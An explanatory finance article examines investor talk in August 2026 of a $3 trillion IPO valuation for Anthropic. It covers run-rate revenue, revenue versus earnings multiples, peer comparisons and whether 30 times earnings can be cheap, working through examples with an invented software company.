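# The August 2026 talk of a $3 trillion valuation for Anthropic

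## Who said Anthropic could be worth $3 trillion?

The Financial Times quoted an unnamed investor who suggested that Anthropic could be worth $3 trillion. Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models and sells them mostly to businesses. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-founded it in San Francisco in 2021. For its first five years it was private, so the public could not buy its shares on a stock exchange. In the summer of 2026 it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and nobody outside the company knew what price it would ask.

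George Hammond wrote the newspaper's report, which appeared on 12 or 13 August 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Half a dozen of Anthropic's backers had told the paper they expected an October IPO at $2 trillion or more. That would have been the largest IPO in history, ahead of the rocket company SpaceX, which had gone public in June at $1.77 trillion. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings to justify its $2 trillion*, counted only six companies in the world worth $2 trillion or more and noted that the chipmaker Broadcom was close to that value.

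In the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Could Be Worth $2 Trillion When It Goes Public* (2026), Anthropic's backers expect its annualised revenue, a yearly figure inferred from recent sales, to reach between $100 billion and $120 billion by the end of 2026, more than ten times its level at the start of the year. Citing growth of 800 per cent a year, one of them said "you'd think at the incredibly low end they would trade at 30 times", to which the Financial Times added "revenue" in brackets. This investor concluded that Anthropic would be a "$3 trillion company", which is 30 times the lower figure of $100 billion.

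Six people expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, and one of them, an investor, reasoned aloud to a figure of $3 trillion. That figure was conditional, and it referred to the price at which the shares would trade, which can differ a good deal from the price at which a company first sells them. Still, the investor meant it as a cautious estimate. The investor called the multiple of 30 the "incredibly low end", and so evidently thought a higher one quite possible.

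Within a day or two, other coverage had dropped or changed some of these details. The headline of Edwards (2026), *Anthropic reportedly plans a $2 trillion IPO in October*, attributed the plan to Anthropic, although the article said the company had not formally fixed a valuation. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Investors Think It’s Worth $2 Trillion* turned the backers' expectation into a target and attributed the revenue forecast to the company, whereas the Financial Times had attributed it to investors. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* printed the quotation without the bracketed word, leaving only "30 times". The surrounding paragraphs made the meaning clear enough, but the omission matters because investors usually quote a different multiple when they talk about shares.

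### What the backers stood to gain

The speaker owned part of Anthropic. The Financial Times pointed out that a listing at $2 trillion could unlock billions of dollars in gains for early investors. Because the newspaper did not name the investor, nobody outside it can tell how large the stake was or when the investor bought it. The date matters a great deal, since someone who bought in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, would roughly triple their money at $3 trillion, while someone who bought in March 2025, at $61.5 billion, would have close to 49 times the original sum, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since.

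In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's backers included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the venture capital firms Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia, and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. For some of them, the valuation can affect their reported earnings well before they sell any shares. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Gerut notes that this result included $53.4 billion of pre-tax, non-operating income, which Amazon attributed primarily to its investments in Anthropic.

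Another of the Financial Times's sources, who had also backed OpenAI and SpaceX, said "It's easy to come up with challenges", but that Anthropic led in performance, in positioning and in "what people want exposure to". The last claim is about buyers' demand. It could well be true, and that demand could support a high price for a while, but it doesn't show what the business will earn.

The Next Web sensibly advised readers to attribute the numbers in circulation carefully rather than dismiss them, since they all came from people who would profit from the listing. Venture capitalists, sovereign wealth funds and other institutions had put just under $100 billion into Anthropic during 2026, at valuations far below $3 trillion. Those purchases are better evidence of what investors thought the company was worth than remarks to a newspaper, which put none of the speaker's money at risk.

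### What the company could say

Anthropic had not named a figure. Several investors told the Financial Times that senior executives had not settled on a valuation target, even in private conversations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anthropic could be the biggest IPO in history* both included this in their summaries. The investors had built their own financial models, largely by extrapolating from the company's recent growth.

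The company declined to comment. It had filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, which put it in what lawyers call a quiet period, with legal limits on what it could say about its finances. The filing was an S-1, the registration document that a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO in the United States. An S-1 contains audited accounts, and eventually the number of shares on offer and a price range. Because Anthropic's was confidential, the regulator could read it but the public could not.

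From June until the S-1 became public, the people who knew Anthropic's accounts best could say very little about them, while people with shares to sell could speak freely. The company had last published a revenue figure in May. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were leading the offering, but the executives had still given no valuation target when The Next Web's *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe’s largest listing in decades* covered the story on 22 August.

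### The Irish Times column, and two different thirties

The $3 trillion figure appeared in the personal finance pages of The Irish Times on 15 August, in *Talk of a $3tn Anthropic valuation shows how markets are changing* (2026). The headline uses Anthropic as evidence for a claim about markets in general. The summary line beneath it, which names no company, expresses unease that investors should consider a share "trading at 30 times earnings" cheap, and adds that one need not be a committed value investor to feel that way. (Value investors look for shares whose price is low compared with the profits or assets behind them.) A photograph caption complains that the discussion of Anthropic's IPO valuation is entirely about revenue, not profit.

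The number 30 appears in both the investor's remark and the column's summary line, but it refers to different measures. The investor was multiplying revenue by 30, while the column's figure is a multiple of earnings. A small invented company shows how much the two measures differ.

Suppose Larch, a company that sells booking software to dentists, has one million shares, and each sells for $30. Its market value is the share price times the number of shares, or $30 million. Over the past year its customers paid it $10 million, which is its revenue. Larch spent $9 million of that on wages, rent, computing bills, interest and tax. The remaining $1 million is its earnings, also known as net profit.

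Investors compare a company's market value with either its yearly earnings or its yearly revenue. Dividing the $30 million market value by earnings of $1 million gives a price-to-earnings multiple of 30. At the same price, the company's revenue multiple is 3, because its revenue is $10 million.

At the multiple the investor proposed for Anthropic, 30 times revenue, Larch would be worth $300 million, or $300 a share. Its earnings would still be $1 million, so its price-to-earnings multiple would be 300. For that multiple to fall to 30 at the same share price and with no growth in sales, Larch would have to earn $10 million on revenue of $10 million, which would mean operating with no costs. A share price of 30 times revenue should therefore cause much more unease than one of 30 times earnings, unless the company is going to grow a great deal.

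The investor was thinking of growth. Wang explained in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, published by Reuters the day before the column appeared, that bankers commonly use revenue multiples for fast-growing software companies that don't yet have steady profits, and rely more on earnings for established ones. Anthropic had barely any profit to base a valuation on. It expected its first quarterly operating profit (profit before interest and tax), $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

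### Why run-rate revenue flatters a company after a strong month

Larch's $10 million was the total of a year's receipts. The investor's calculation used run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve.

Larch takes in about $833,000 in an average month. Suppose several large clinics sign up in December and pay one-off set-up fees, bringing the month's sales to $1.2 million. Multiplied by twelve, that gives a run-rate of $14.4 million, 44 per cent more than the company took in over the whole year. In January sales are $900,000, and the run-rate drops to $10.8 million. A $300,000 difference between the two months changes the run-rate by $3.6 million, because the calculation counts December's one-off fees twelve times. A buyer who pays 30 times run-rate revenue would pay $108 million more for Larch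 on the December figure than on the January one.

Anthropic's own method is close to this. Martin Peers of The Information described annualised revenue as roughly the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, and complained that it was "not exactly what investors need to know". Evans (2026) gives the company's formula more precisely as revenue over the previous 28 days multiplied by 13. A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so differences in the number of working days per month don't affect the figure. An unusually good four weeks would still inflate it, because their revenue is multiplied by 13.

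There is still a fair case for using run-rate. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May. When a company grows that fast, its revenue over the past twelve months reflects a much smaller business than the one it now runs. The figures are also roughly consistent. Anthropic projected revenue of at least $10.9 billion for the second quarter, or $43.6 billion annualized. That is a little below the May run-rate, as you would expect for a quarter that began with a run-rate of $30 billion and grew steeply.

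A valuation based on a single month can also be too low. In June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, and the company briefly withdrew its two leading models. Two investors told the Financial Times that the controls slowed revenue growth that month, and that business then recovered.

Comparisons with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, need one more adjustment. Many customers buy access to the models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the payment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only the part it receives, so the same sale looks larger in Anthropic's figures.

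### What investors had paid before August

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation comes from its latest sale of shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new cash. The new investors bought a little under 7 per cent of the company, and the price they paid sets the notional value of the other 93 per cent.

Between such rounds, investors and employees can trade a private company's existing shares on a secondary market. None of the money goes to the company. If a Larch employee sold 500 shares to an eager buyer at $45 each, the deal would imply a market value of $45 million for Larch, although the buyer had paid only $22,500.

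The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* lists Anthropic's funding rounds from March 2025 onwards. The last row below is a secondary-market price.

| Date | Implied valuation | Source of the price | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Funding round | – |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Funding round | 3.0 times |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | Funding round | 2.1 times |
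| May 2026 | $965 billion | Funding round | 2.5 times |
| July 2026 | About $1.2 trillion | Secondary trades | 1.2 times |

O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* that the February round had already placed Anthropic beside those two companies among the world's most valuable start-ups. Three months later, it fell just short of becoming the first private company worth $1 trillion, according to Roytburg (2026) in *What’s rarer than a unicorn?*. Expectations for the IPO rose as fast. In December 2025, The Irish Times' *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* (2025) discussed a valuation of $350 billion, about a ninth of the $3 trillion in the same newspaper's headline the following August.

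Eric Ries, who advises Anthropic on its governance, tried to interest people in the company at a valuation of $5 billion, but nobody wanted it. He later heard the same people begging to buy at $500 billion, $800 billion or $1 trillion. "I'm reflexively sceptical any time people are willing to pay any price," Ries said in June.

Investors' eagerness does not explain the whole rise, because revenue grew faster than the valuation. At the September 2025 round, run-rate revenue was roughly $5 billion and investors paid about 37 times that. In May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion and a run-rate of $47 billion, they paid between 20 and 21 times. Over those eight months, the valuation grew more than fivefold and the run-rate more than ninefold. The investor who proposed 30 times revenue in August was assuming that the multiple would rise again, with the public paying about 50% more for each dollar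 of revenue than professional investors had paid in May.

The July figure of $1.2 trillion needs the most care. It came from Caplight, a platform for trading private shares, and completed deals were uncommon, according to Quartz (2026). *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that brokers could find almost no one willing to sell, and that this scarcity was pushing the price up without any new revenue or product. In a funding round, institutions inspect the business and negotiate over billions of dollars of stock. On the secondary market, as Tom's Hardware describes it, buyers and sellers make individual deals in private, and few insiders will sell their shares. Such a price shows what the keenest buyers will pay for a small number of shares, so it is weak evidence of what the whole company would fetch if a large block came up for sale.

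Still, the price was of some use. In April 2026, when Anthropic's last funding round had valued it at $380 billion, the head of the trading platform Forge Global said its valuation was hovering around $1 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). A month later, institutions invested $65 billion at very nearly that valuation. The July price was also closer than the August talk to the maximum of $1.4 trillion that Anthropic aimed for in its 10 November filing, cited in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026).

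## How does 30 times revenue come to $3 trillion?

The investor took 30 times $100 billion, the lower of the backers' forecasts for run-rate revenue at the end of 2026. Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of the fund manager Atreides Management, had already given the same valuation in June, when he said on a podcast, "I think Anthropic is worth $3 trillion today" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*). Like the investor, he based his figure on the revenue expected at the end of the year.

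In August the company was some way short of $100 billion. Its run-rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026). The backers were discussing an October listing, and the investor was pricing it on revenue that they expected by December. The choice of date makes a large difference to the result:

| Revenue figure | Amount | $3 trillion as a multiple of it | Value at 30 times |
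|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 64 | $1.4 trillion |
| Estimated sales for the whole of 2026 | $60 billion | 50 | $1.8 trillion |
| Run-rate, end of July 2026 | $65 billion | 46 | $1.95 trillion |
| Expected run-rate, end of 2026 (low) | $100 billion | 30 | $3 trillion |
| Expected run-rate, end of 2026 (high) | $120 billion | 25 | $3.6 trillion |
| Company projection for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 15–16 | $5.7–6 trillion |

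In August, "30 times revenue" could therefore describe valuations a trillion dollars apart, depending on the revenue figure used. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* used it for a valuation of $2 trillion, which it divided by the July run-rate.

The $60 billion in the table is Buntz's rough estimate of Anthropic's actual sales in 2026. Buntz added the first quarter's $4.8 billion to the $10.9 billion projected for the second, then assumed monthly sales would rise gradually to $10 billion in December. The total is half of December's annual run-rate because sales were much smaller early in the year. The estimate now looks a little high. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gives $17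 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic would need nearly $27 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $60 billion.

A run-rate is easy to confuse with a year's sales. ION Analytics put Anthropic's revenue "across all of 2025" at $10 billion, which is close to the run-rate at the end of that year and can't be the total. The company took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Even if the fourth quarter had matched the first quarter of 2026, the year's revenue would have been little more than $7 billion, and a $3 trillion valuation is over 400 times that.

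### Growth of 800 per cent leads to $2.4 trillion

The investor justified the multiple by saying that Anthropic was growing 800 per cent a year. Growth of 800 per cent makes a figure nine times as large, so Anthropic's run-rate would rise from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion a year later. Thirty times $81 billion is about $2.43 trillion.

The run-rate would have to grow by just over 1,000 per cent to reach the $100 billion in the investor's calculation, and by more than 1,200 per cent to reach $120 billion. The valuation implied by the quoted growth rate therefore differs from the quoted valuation by $570 billion. The investor may have been rounding or may have meant a different twelve-month period.

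Other measures of growth vary widely. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times that of a year earlier, which is growth of over 1,300 per cent. Over the first seven months of 2026, the run-rate rose by about 620 per cent. A figure of 800 per cent is within that range and reasonable to quote, but it doesn't produce $3 trillion.

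It was also a good forecast for the autumn. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 11 November that the company's latest filing gave a run-rate of $81 billion, exactly 800 per cent above the figure for the end of 2025.

### Pricing a company by its peers

The investor gave no basis for the number 30 other than the growth rate. Bankers normally get such a number from comparables, which are listed companies whose multiples they use to price another company. Larch, the invented company that sells booking software to dentists, can serve as an example.

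Suppose two listed companies, Maple and Alder, also sell software to clinics, and each has yearly revenue of $50 million. Maple's sales are growing by 10 per cent a year and its market value is $200 million, a revenue multiple of 4. Alder's are growing by 20 per cent and its market value is $400 million, a multiple of 8. In both cases investors are paying 0.4 times revenue for each percentage point of growth. Larch is growing by 15 per cent, so at that rate its multiple would be 6. But Larch keeps less of each dollar of revenue as profit than Maple or Alder, so the banker lowers the multiple to 5. Larch's revenue is $10 million, so the banker values it at $50 million.

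Each step leaves room for judgement, most of all the choice of peers. A banker who wanted a higher price could exclude Maple for growing too slowly, apply Alder's multiple of 8 and get $80 million.

Choosing companies to compare with Anthropic was hard because no listed American company earned most of its revenue from a leading AI model. Four companies came up as comparisons in August. The first three multiples below are from Wang's report for Reuters and use analysts' revenue forecasts for 2026. The figure for Nebius is from the Financial Times, as reported by The Next Web.

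| Company | Revenue multiple | Reason for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir (business software) | 53 | Rapid growth and exposure to AI |
| SpaceX (rockets, satellites, AI) | 41.6 | Investors price it partly on its expected future scale |
| Cloudflare (internet infrastructure) | 41.6 | Fast-growing mix of software and infrastructure |
| Nebius (cloud computing) | About 55 | Investors treat it as a beneficiary of AI |

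SpaceX had acquired xAI, which develops AI models, so it is a closer match than it may seem. Still, each of these companies resembles Anthropic in one respect and differs in several others.

### Why the bankers looked two years ahead

Wang reported that Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, and that bankers and investors were applying their multiples to forecasts that far out. Wang's sources said this was less typical than using a nearer year. They attributed the choice to the business's very fast growth and the difficulty of finding benchmarks for a company still spending so heavily on AI infrastructure. Computing power, model training and hiring were absorbing much of the revenue, and investors were betting that these costs would grow more slowly than sales.

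The method had recent precedents. Backers of Cerebras Systems, a maker of AI chips, cited expected 2028 revenue before its IPO earlier in 2026, and SpaceX's projections ran as far as 2029. These examples show that buyers will accept the method, but both companies had listed only months before, so nobody could yet know whether the forecasts were accurate.

When a company is growing, using a later year's revenue lowers its multiple. At $3 trillion, Anthropic would trade at 15 or 16 times its projected 2028 revenue, compared with 46 times its July run-rate. A fair comparison has to move the peers' revenue forward too. In May, *AI at Discount* (Tunguz, 2026) put expected growth over the following year at 62 per cent for Palantir and 29 per cent for Cloudflare. If both companies kept that up for two years, Palantir's multiple would fall from 53 to about 20 and Cloudflare's from 41.6 to 25. Anthropic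 at $3 trillion would then have the lowest multiple of the three. This is probably the best argument the investor could have made, but it depends entirely on Anthropic hitting its 2028 revenue target.

The projection is also awkward for the investor because it implies much slower growth. A year's revenue roughly equals the run-rate in the middle of that year, so the projection puts the run-rate at about $195 billion in mid-2028. If Anthropic ended 2026 at $100 billion to $120 billion, it would grow by roughly 40 to 55 per cent a year from then until mid-2028. By comparison, Palantir's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 93 per cent on the year before. A company heading for an IPO has good reason to give projections it can beat, so actual growth may be faster. But on the company's own numbers, growth of 800 per cent was about to end, and investors buying at the IPO would be paying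 for the growth after that.

Applying the peers' 2026 multiples to a 2028 forecast gives absurd results. Richmond (2026), in *Top Market Strategist Warns Anthropic’s 40-50x Revenue Multiple*, wrote that Anthropic was building its IPO on the 2028 projection and "targeting" 40 to 50 times revenue, citing Reuters. Wang had given the peers' multiples but mentioned no such target. At 40 to 50 times the projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, Anthropic would be worth $7.6 trillion to $10 trillion. By comparison, Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion when Tunguz asked how long Anthropic would need to overtake it.

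### Was 30 times a modest multiple?

A multiple of 30 looks modest beside multiples of 42 to 55, and Anthropic was growing many times faster than the companies on the list. Turner, in *Anthropic Eyes Record-Breaking $2tn IPO*, called it "comparatively conservative". The Next Web argued that $2 trillion, at 43 times the May run-rate, was below what the market already paid for businesses with a fraction of Anthropic's growth. In June, when SpaceX was valued at over 90 times revenue, the economist Noah Smith made a similar point in The Irish Times about Anthropic's $965 billion valuation.

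Investors pay more for companies that grow faster. Meritech (2026), an investment firm that tracks more than 100 listed software companies, estimated that one extra percentage point of revenue growth raised a company's multiple by the same amount as 3.8 extra points of cash-flow margin.

The comparison uses two different measures of revenue. The investor's 30 is a multiple of the run-rate expected in December, whereas the multiples for Palantir, SpaceX and Cloudflare are based on sales for the whole of 2026. The choice matters little for Palantir, because its second-quarter revenue times four is $7.7 billion, close to the roughly $8.15 billion it expected for the year. But Anthropic's December run-rate is twice its sales for the year, on Buntz's estimate. At $3 trillion, Anthropic would trade at 50 times its 2026 sales, a little below Palantir and well above SpaceX and Cloudflare. The Next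 Web's method gives a similar answer, since $3 trillion is 64 times the May run-rate, more than any of the four. The argument that the valuation is modest holds up reasonably well at $2 trillion, but at $3 trillion it depends on the 2028 forecast.

#### The peers were outliers

Palantir and Cloudflare were among the most expensive software shares in the world. In mid-August, the median company tracked by Meritech traded at 4.3 times its latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Only 14 companies traded above 10 times the next year's expected revenue, and 63 per cent traded below 5 times. The gap between Palantir and the typical company had been the widest on record over the previous two years or so, but had narrowed in recent months.

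The ten most expensive companies in Meritech's list had a median multiple of 19.9. At that multiple, Anthropic's expected $100 billion gives a valuation of $2 trillion, which the other backers had in mind. The July run-rate gives $1.3 trillion, close to the price in that month's secondary trades. The investor could get to $3 trillion only by using a multiple from the very top of the market.

Faster growth does not reliably bring a higher multiple either. In *A Winner in Every Category*, Tunguz (2026) compared two security software companies. CrowdStrike was growing by 23 per cent and traded at 34.4 times forward revenue, while Rubrik was growing by 46 per cent and traded at 10.4 times. By Tunguz's figures, Cloudflare's multiple rose from 23 in May to 32.6 in August. A banker who valued Anthropic using Cloudflare's multiple alone would have raised the valuation by about 40 per cent over those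 three months, even if Anthropic's revenue had not changed.

The usual adjustment for growth doesn't work for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Meritech divides each company's multiple by its growth rate, as in the Larch example, and gets a median of 0.90 for the ten most expensive companies. At 800 per cent growth, that would imply a multiple of 720 and, on revenue of $100 billion, a value of $72 trillion, which is 15 times Nvidia's. The method works for companies that grow by 20 or 30 per cent and may keep doing so for years. Nobody expects 800 per cent growth to last, so a banker has to guess how quickly it will slow, and comparing Anthropic with its peers doesn't help with that guess.

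The comparison is also somewhat circular. Buntz points out that the high multiples of Palantir and Nebius reflect enthusiasm for the same AI boom that Anthropic's listing was supposed to validate. If that enthusiasm faded, their valuations and Anthropic's would probably fall together. Turner notes that SpaceX's value briefly rose above $2 trillion after its June debut, but its shares had already drifted back towards the IPO price. Mike O'Rourke, a market strategist whom Richmond quotes, called Anthropic "incredible" but warned that "the multiple you want to pay for assets is where the risk is".

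#### Anthropic is larger and has heavier costs

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion was about six times Palantir's $1.9 billion and more than 16 times Cloudflare's $696 million. A small company can grow enough to justify a high multiple by winning a modest amount of new business. At 53 times expected revenue, Palantir was worth roughly $430 billion, a seventh of the valuation the investor proposed for Anthropic.

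The companies' costs also differ, and a multiple of revenue doesn't account for this unless the banker adjusts for it. Anthropic has to buy enormous amounts of computing power. Buntz counted commitments of more than $130 billion to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services alone. In May, Anthropic traded at 17 times Tunguz's estimate of its next year's revenue, compared with 49 times for Palantir. Tunguz thought the discount was rational because investors could not yet tell whether Anthropic would become a high-margin software business or "a capital-intensive utility". Tunguz also cited Anthropic's need for capital, the volatility of its growth and the political risk.

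Anthropic's revenue is larger partly because it includes the cloud providers' cut. Nolan reports that nearly half of it comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept a fifth of each payment, for example, counting only Anthropic's share would reduce $100 billion of revenue to about $90 billion, and the valuation at 30 times revenue would fall by about $300 billion.

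#### Few companies have kept such a multiple

Buntz compared the valuations of well-known companies at their IPOs with their revenue in the last full year before listing. Amazon went public in 1997 at 27.8 times revenue and Facebook in 2012 at 28 times, so a multiple near 30 has precedents. But Amazon's revenue was $16 million and Facebook's was $3.7 billion. Saudi Aramco, which listed at $1.7 trillion in 2019, had a multiple of 4.8. Only SpaceX combined a valuation above $1 trillion with a very high multiple, about 95, and it had been public for two months.

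Nvidia is the best example on the investor's side. It traded at 22 times its yearly revenue of $215 billion, which shows that a very large company can trade at more than 20 times revenue. If Anthropic reached $200 billion in revenue in 2028 and traded at the same multiple, it would be worth $4.4 trillion, and someone who had paid $3 trillion would have done well. At 10 times revenue, which is still more than most software companies get, it would be worth $2 trillion and the buyer would have lost a third. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on profit, and Nvidia keeps an unusually large share of its sales as profit.

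#### Growth slows with size

*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) examines how fast American listed companies of different sizes grew between 1950 and 2024. Companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars, grew by an average of 7 per cent a year over five years. Those that started at $8 billion to $12 billion averaged 5.7 per cent, and their growth rates varied less. The paper tests OpenAI's forecast that its sales would grow by nearly 73 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. In more than 16,400 five-year records of companies with at least $6.5 billion in sales, no company grew that fast.

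If Anthropic's sales in 2026 come to $60 billion, its projection implies growth of about 80 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. Sustaining that pace for two years is much easier than for five, so the historical record doesn't rule it out. Anthropic had also been breaking records. It told investors that its run-rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the three years to early 2026. Morgan Stanley's summary of a follow-up to the study says that such historical rates can change and that OpenAI's forecast is not impossible. It adds that most of the fastest-growing companies grew that fast by buying other businesses.

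You and Bye considered two explanations for the surge. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of sales that will soon fade, much as OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT. Or each improvement in the models may bring in new customers, in which case growth could stay high for as long as the models keep improving. ION Analytics described a scenario, though not as the most likely one, in which finance directors balk at the bills, cheaper Chinese models catch up, and a price war with Google and OpenAI follows.

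The slowdown had begun by the time Anthropic published its third-quarter results in November. Revenue rose by about 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after rising by more than 140 per cent from the first to the second. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would grow by about 370 per cent a year, less than half the rate on which the investor had based the multiple of 30.

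## Can a share at 30 times earnings be cheap?

The Irish Times column expressed unease about a share at 30 times earnings, a far lower valuation than the investor's 30 times revenue. A share at 30 times earnings can be cheap, but only if the company's profits grow quickly for many years.

### The growth that a multiple of 30 requires

Larch, the invented booking-software company, earns $1 a share and its shares cost $30. Dividing the earnings by the price gives an earnings yield of 3.3 per cent. If the shares cost $15, the yield would be 6.7 per cent.

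Investors compare this yield with the return on government bonds, which are much safer. A bond's interest is fixed in dollars, while a company can usually raise its prices with inflation, so it is fairer to use the bond's real yield, which is its yield after inflation. Figures for 15 April 2026 in GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* imply a real yield of about 1.1 per cent on ten-year US government bonds. A share at 30 times earnings offered 2.2 percentage points more to compensate for the risk that profits would fall.

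The earnings yield leaves out growth, which is the main reason anyone pays 30 times earnings. A standard formula brings it in:

forward multiple = (1 − g/ROE) ÷ (r − g)

- The forward multiple is the share price divided by next year's expected earnings per share.
- g is the yearly growth rate of earnings, which the formula assumes will continue for ever.
- ROE is the return on equity, here the extra yearly profit the company makes on each dollar of earnings it reinvests.
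- r is the required return, the yearly return investors demand for holding the share.

To grow, a company has to reinvest a fraction g/ROE of its earnings, so the top of the formula is the fraction it can pay out to shareholders. Dividing that by r − g gives today's price for a payout that grows forever.

Suppose Larch will earn $1 million next year, investors require 8 per cent, and the return on equity is 25 per cent. To grow by 5.4 per cent, Larch needs $54,000 of extra profit the year after. At 25 cents of profit per dollar reinvested, that takes about $215,000, which leaves $785,000 to pay out. Dividing that by 2.6 per cent, the required return minus the growth rate, values Larch at about $30 million, or 30 times earnings. With growth of 1.8 per cent, Larch would reinvest about $73,000 and pay out $927,000, but it would be worth about $15 million.

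A difference of 3.6 percentage points in growth therefore doubles the price. The price is just as sensitive to the required return. If Larch grows by 5.4 per cent and investors require 7 per cent instead of 8, the multiple rises from 30 to about 49, and if they require 9 per cent, it drops to 22. Nobody can forecast growth or the required return precisely decades ahead, so careful people can easily disagree about whether 30 is cheap.

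Assuming growth for ever is also unrealistic for a fast-growing company, which would eventually become larger than the economy. Analysts often use two stages instead. In the version the CFA Institute describes, the company first retains most of its earnings and grows at an above-average rate. Later it pays out more, grows more slowly, and its return on equity falls to the return investors require. Growth then adds nothing to the price, so if both returns are 8 per cent, the formula gives a multiple of 12.5 whatever the growth rate.

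A buyer at 30 times earnings should therefore expect the multiple to fall eventually. Suppose Larch's multiple falls to 15 after ten years. For the buyer to earn 8 per cent a year, Larch's earnings would have to grow by about 13.5 per cent a year, to roughly three and a half times their starting level.

### Where 30 stood in August 2026

Benjamin Graham, the American investor whose books laid the basis for value investing, advised cautious buyers to pay no more than about 15 times a company's average earnings over three years. Wharton Magazine's *Do Growth Stocks Ultimately Justify Their Price?* cites a higher limit of 20 times average earnings from Graham and his co-author David Dodd. Both limits use an average so that one unusually good year cannot make an expensive share look cheap.

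The economist Robert Shiller applied the same idea to the whole market. The Shiller ratio, or cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), divides the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. Fortune (2021) explains that a spike in profits makes shares look artificially cheap on one year's earnings, while a collapse makes them look extremely expensive. During the pandemic, for example, the index's earnings fell by over 32 per cent in 2020, and its ordinary multiple rose from 22.8 to more than 39 in a year, although investors mostly expected profits to recover.

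The Shiller ratio reached 40.91 in July 2026, its highest since August 2000, according to The Motley Fool's *As 26-Year Stock Market Milestone Approaches, History Points to What Comes Next* (2026). It was still about 41 around the start of September. Real Investment Advice's *Market Valuation* notes that the ratio has been higher only once since 1881, in the last months of the dot-com bubble.

The ordinary multiples were much less extreme. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, put the S&P 500 at 26.4 times trailing earnings and 19.6 times forward earnings on 28 August. Two weeks earlier, Gerut gave averages of roughly 34 and 25 for the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies. The long-run median in the table comes from an investor quoted in Findependence Hub's *Connectively experts on elevated CAPE ratio*.

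| Yardstick | Multiple | Earnings yield |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's ceiling, on average earnings | 15 | 6.7% |
| Shiller ratio, long-run median | 17 | 5.9% |
| Shiller ratio, July 2026 | 40.9 | 2.4% |
| S&P 500, forward, ten-year average | 19.0 | 5.3% |
| S&P 500, forward, 28 August 2026 | 19.6 | 5.1% |
| S&P 500, trailing, ten-year average | 23.5 | 4.3% |
| S&P 500, trailing, 28 August 2026 | 26.4 | 3.8% |
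| Nasdaq 100, forward, August 2026 | 25 | 4.0% |
| Nasdaq 100, trailing, August 2026 | 34 | 2.9% |

A share at 30 times trailing earnings was thus twice as expensive as Graham would have allowed, somewhat more expensive than the S&P 500 and a little cheaper than the average company in the Nasdaq 100. It was cheaper than most of the giants. Dividing the market values in Gerut's article by each company's profit for its last full financial year gives about 28 for Microsoft, 34 for Alphabet, 40 for Apple and 42 for Nvidia. Someone who spent the summer looking at those shares could well have called 30 times earnings cheap by comparison.

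Tully (2025), in *The S&P 500's new record high comes with a very costly catch*, calculated that the S&P 500 as a whole had reached 29.85 times earnings in August 2025. The index's forward multiple fell from 23.1 at the end of October 2025, as Butters reported at the time, to 20.0 on 7 August 2026, according to FactSet, the data company where Butters works. Share prices had risen, but analysts' profit forecasts had risen faster.

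The forward figures depend on those forecasts. The S&P 500 is at 26.4 times past earnings and 19.6 times forecast earnings, which implies that profits over the next twelve months will be about 35 per cent higher than over the last twelve. The Nasdaq 100 figures imply almost the same growth.

### The case for a higher norm

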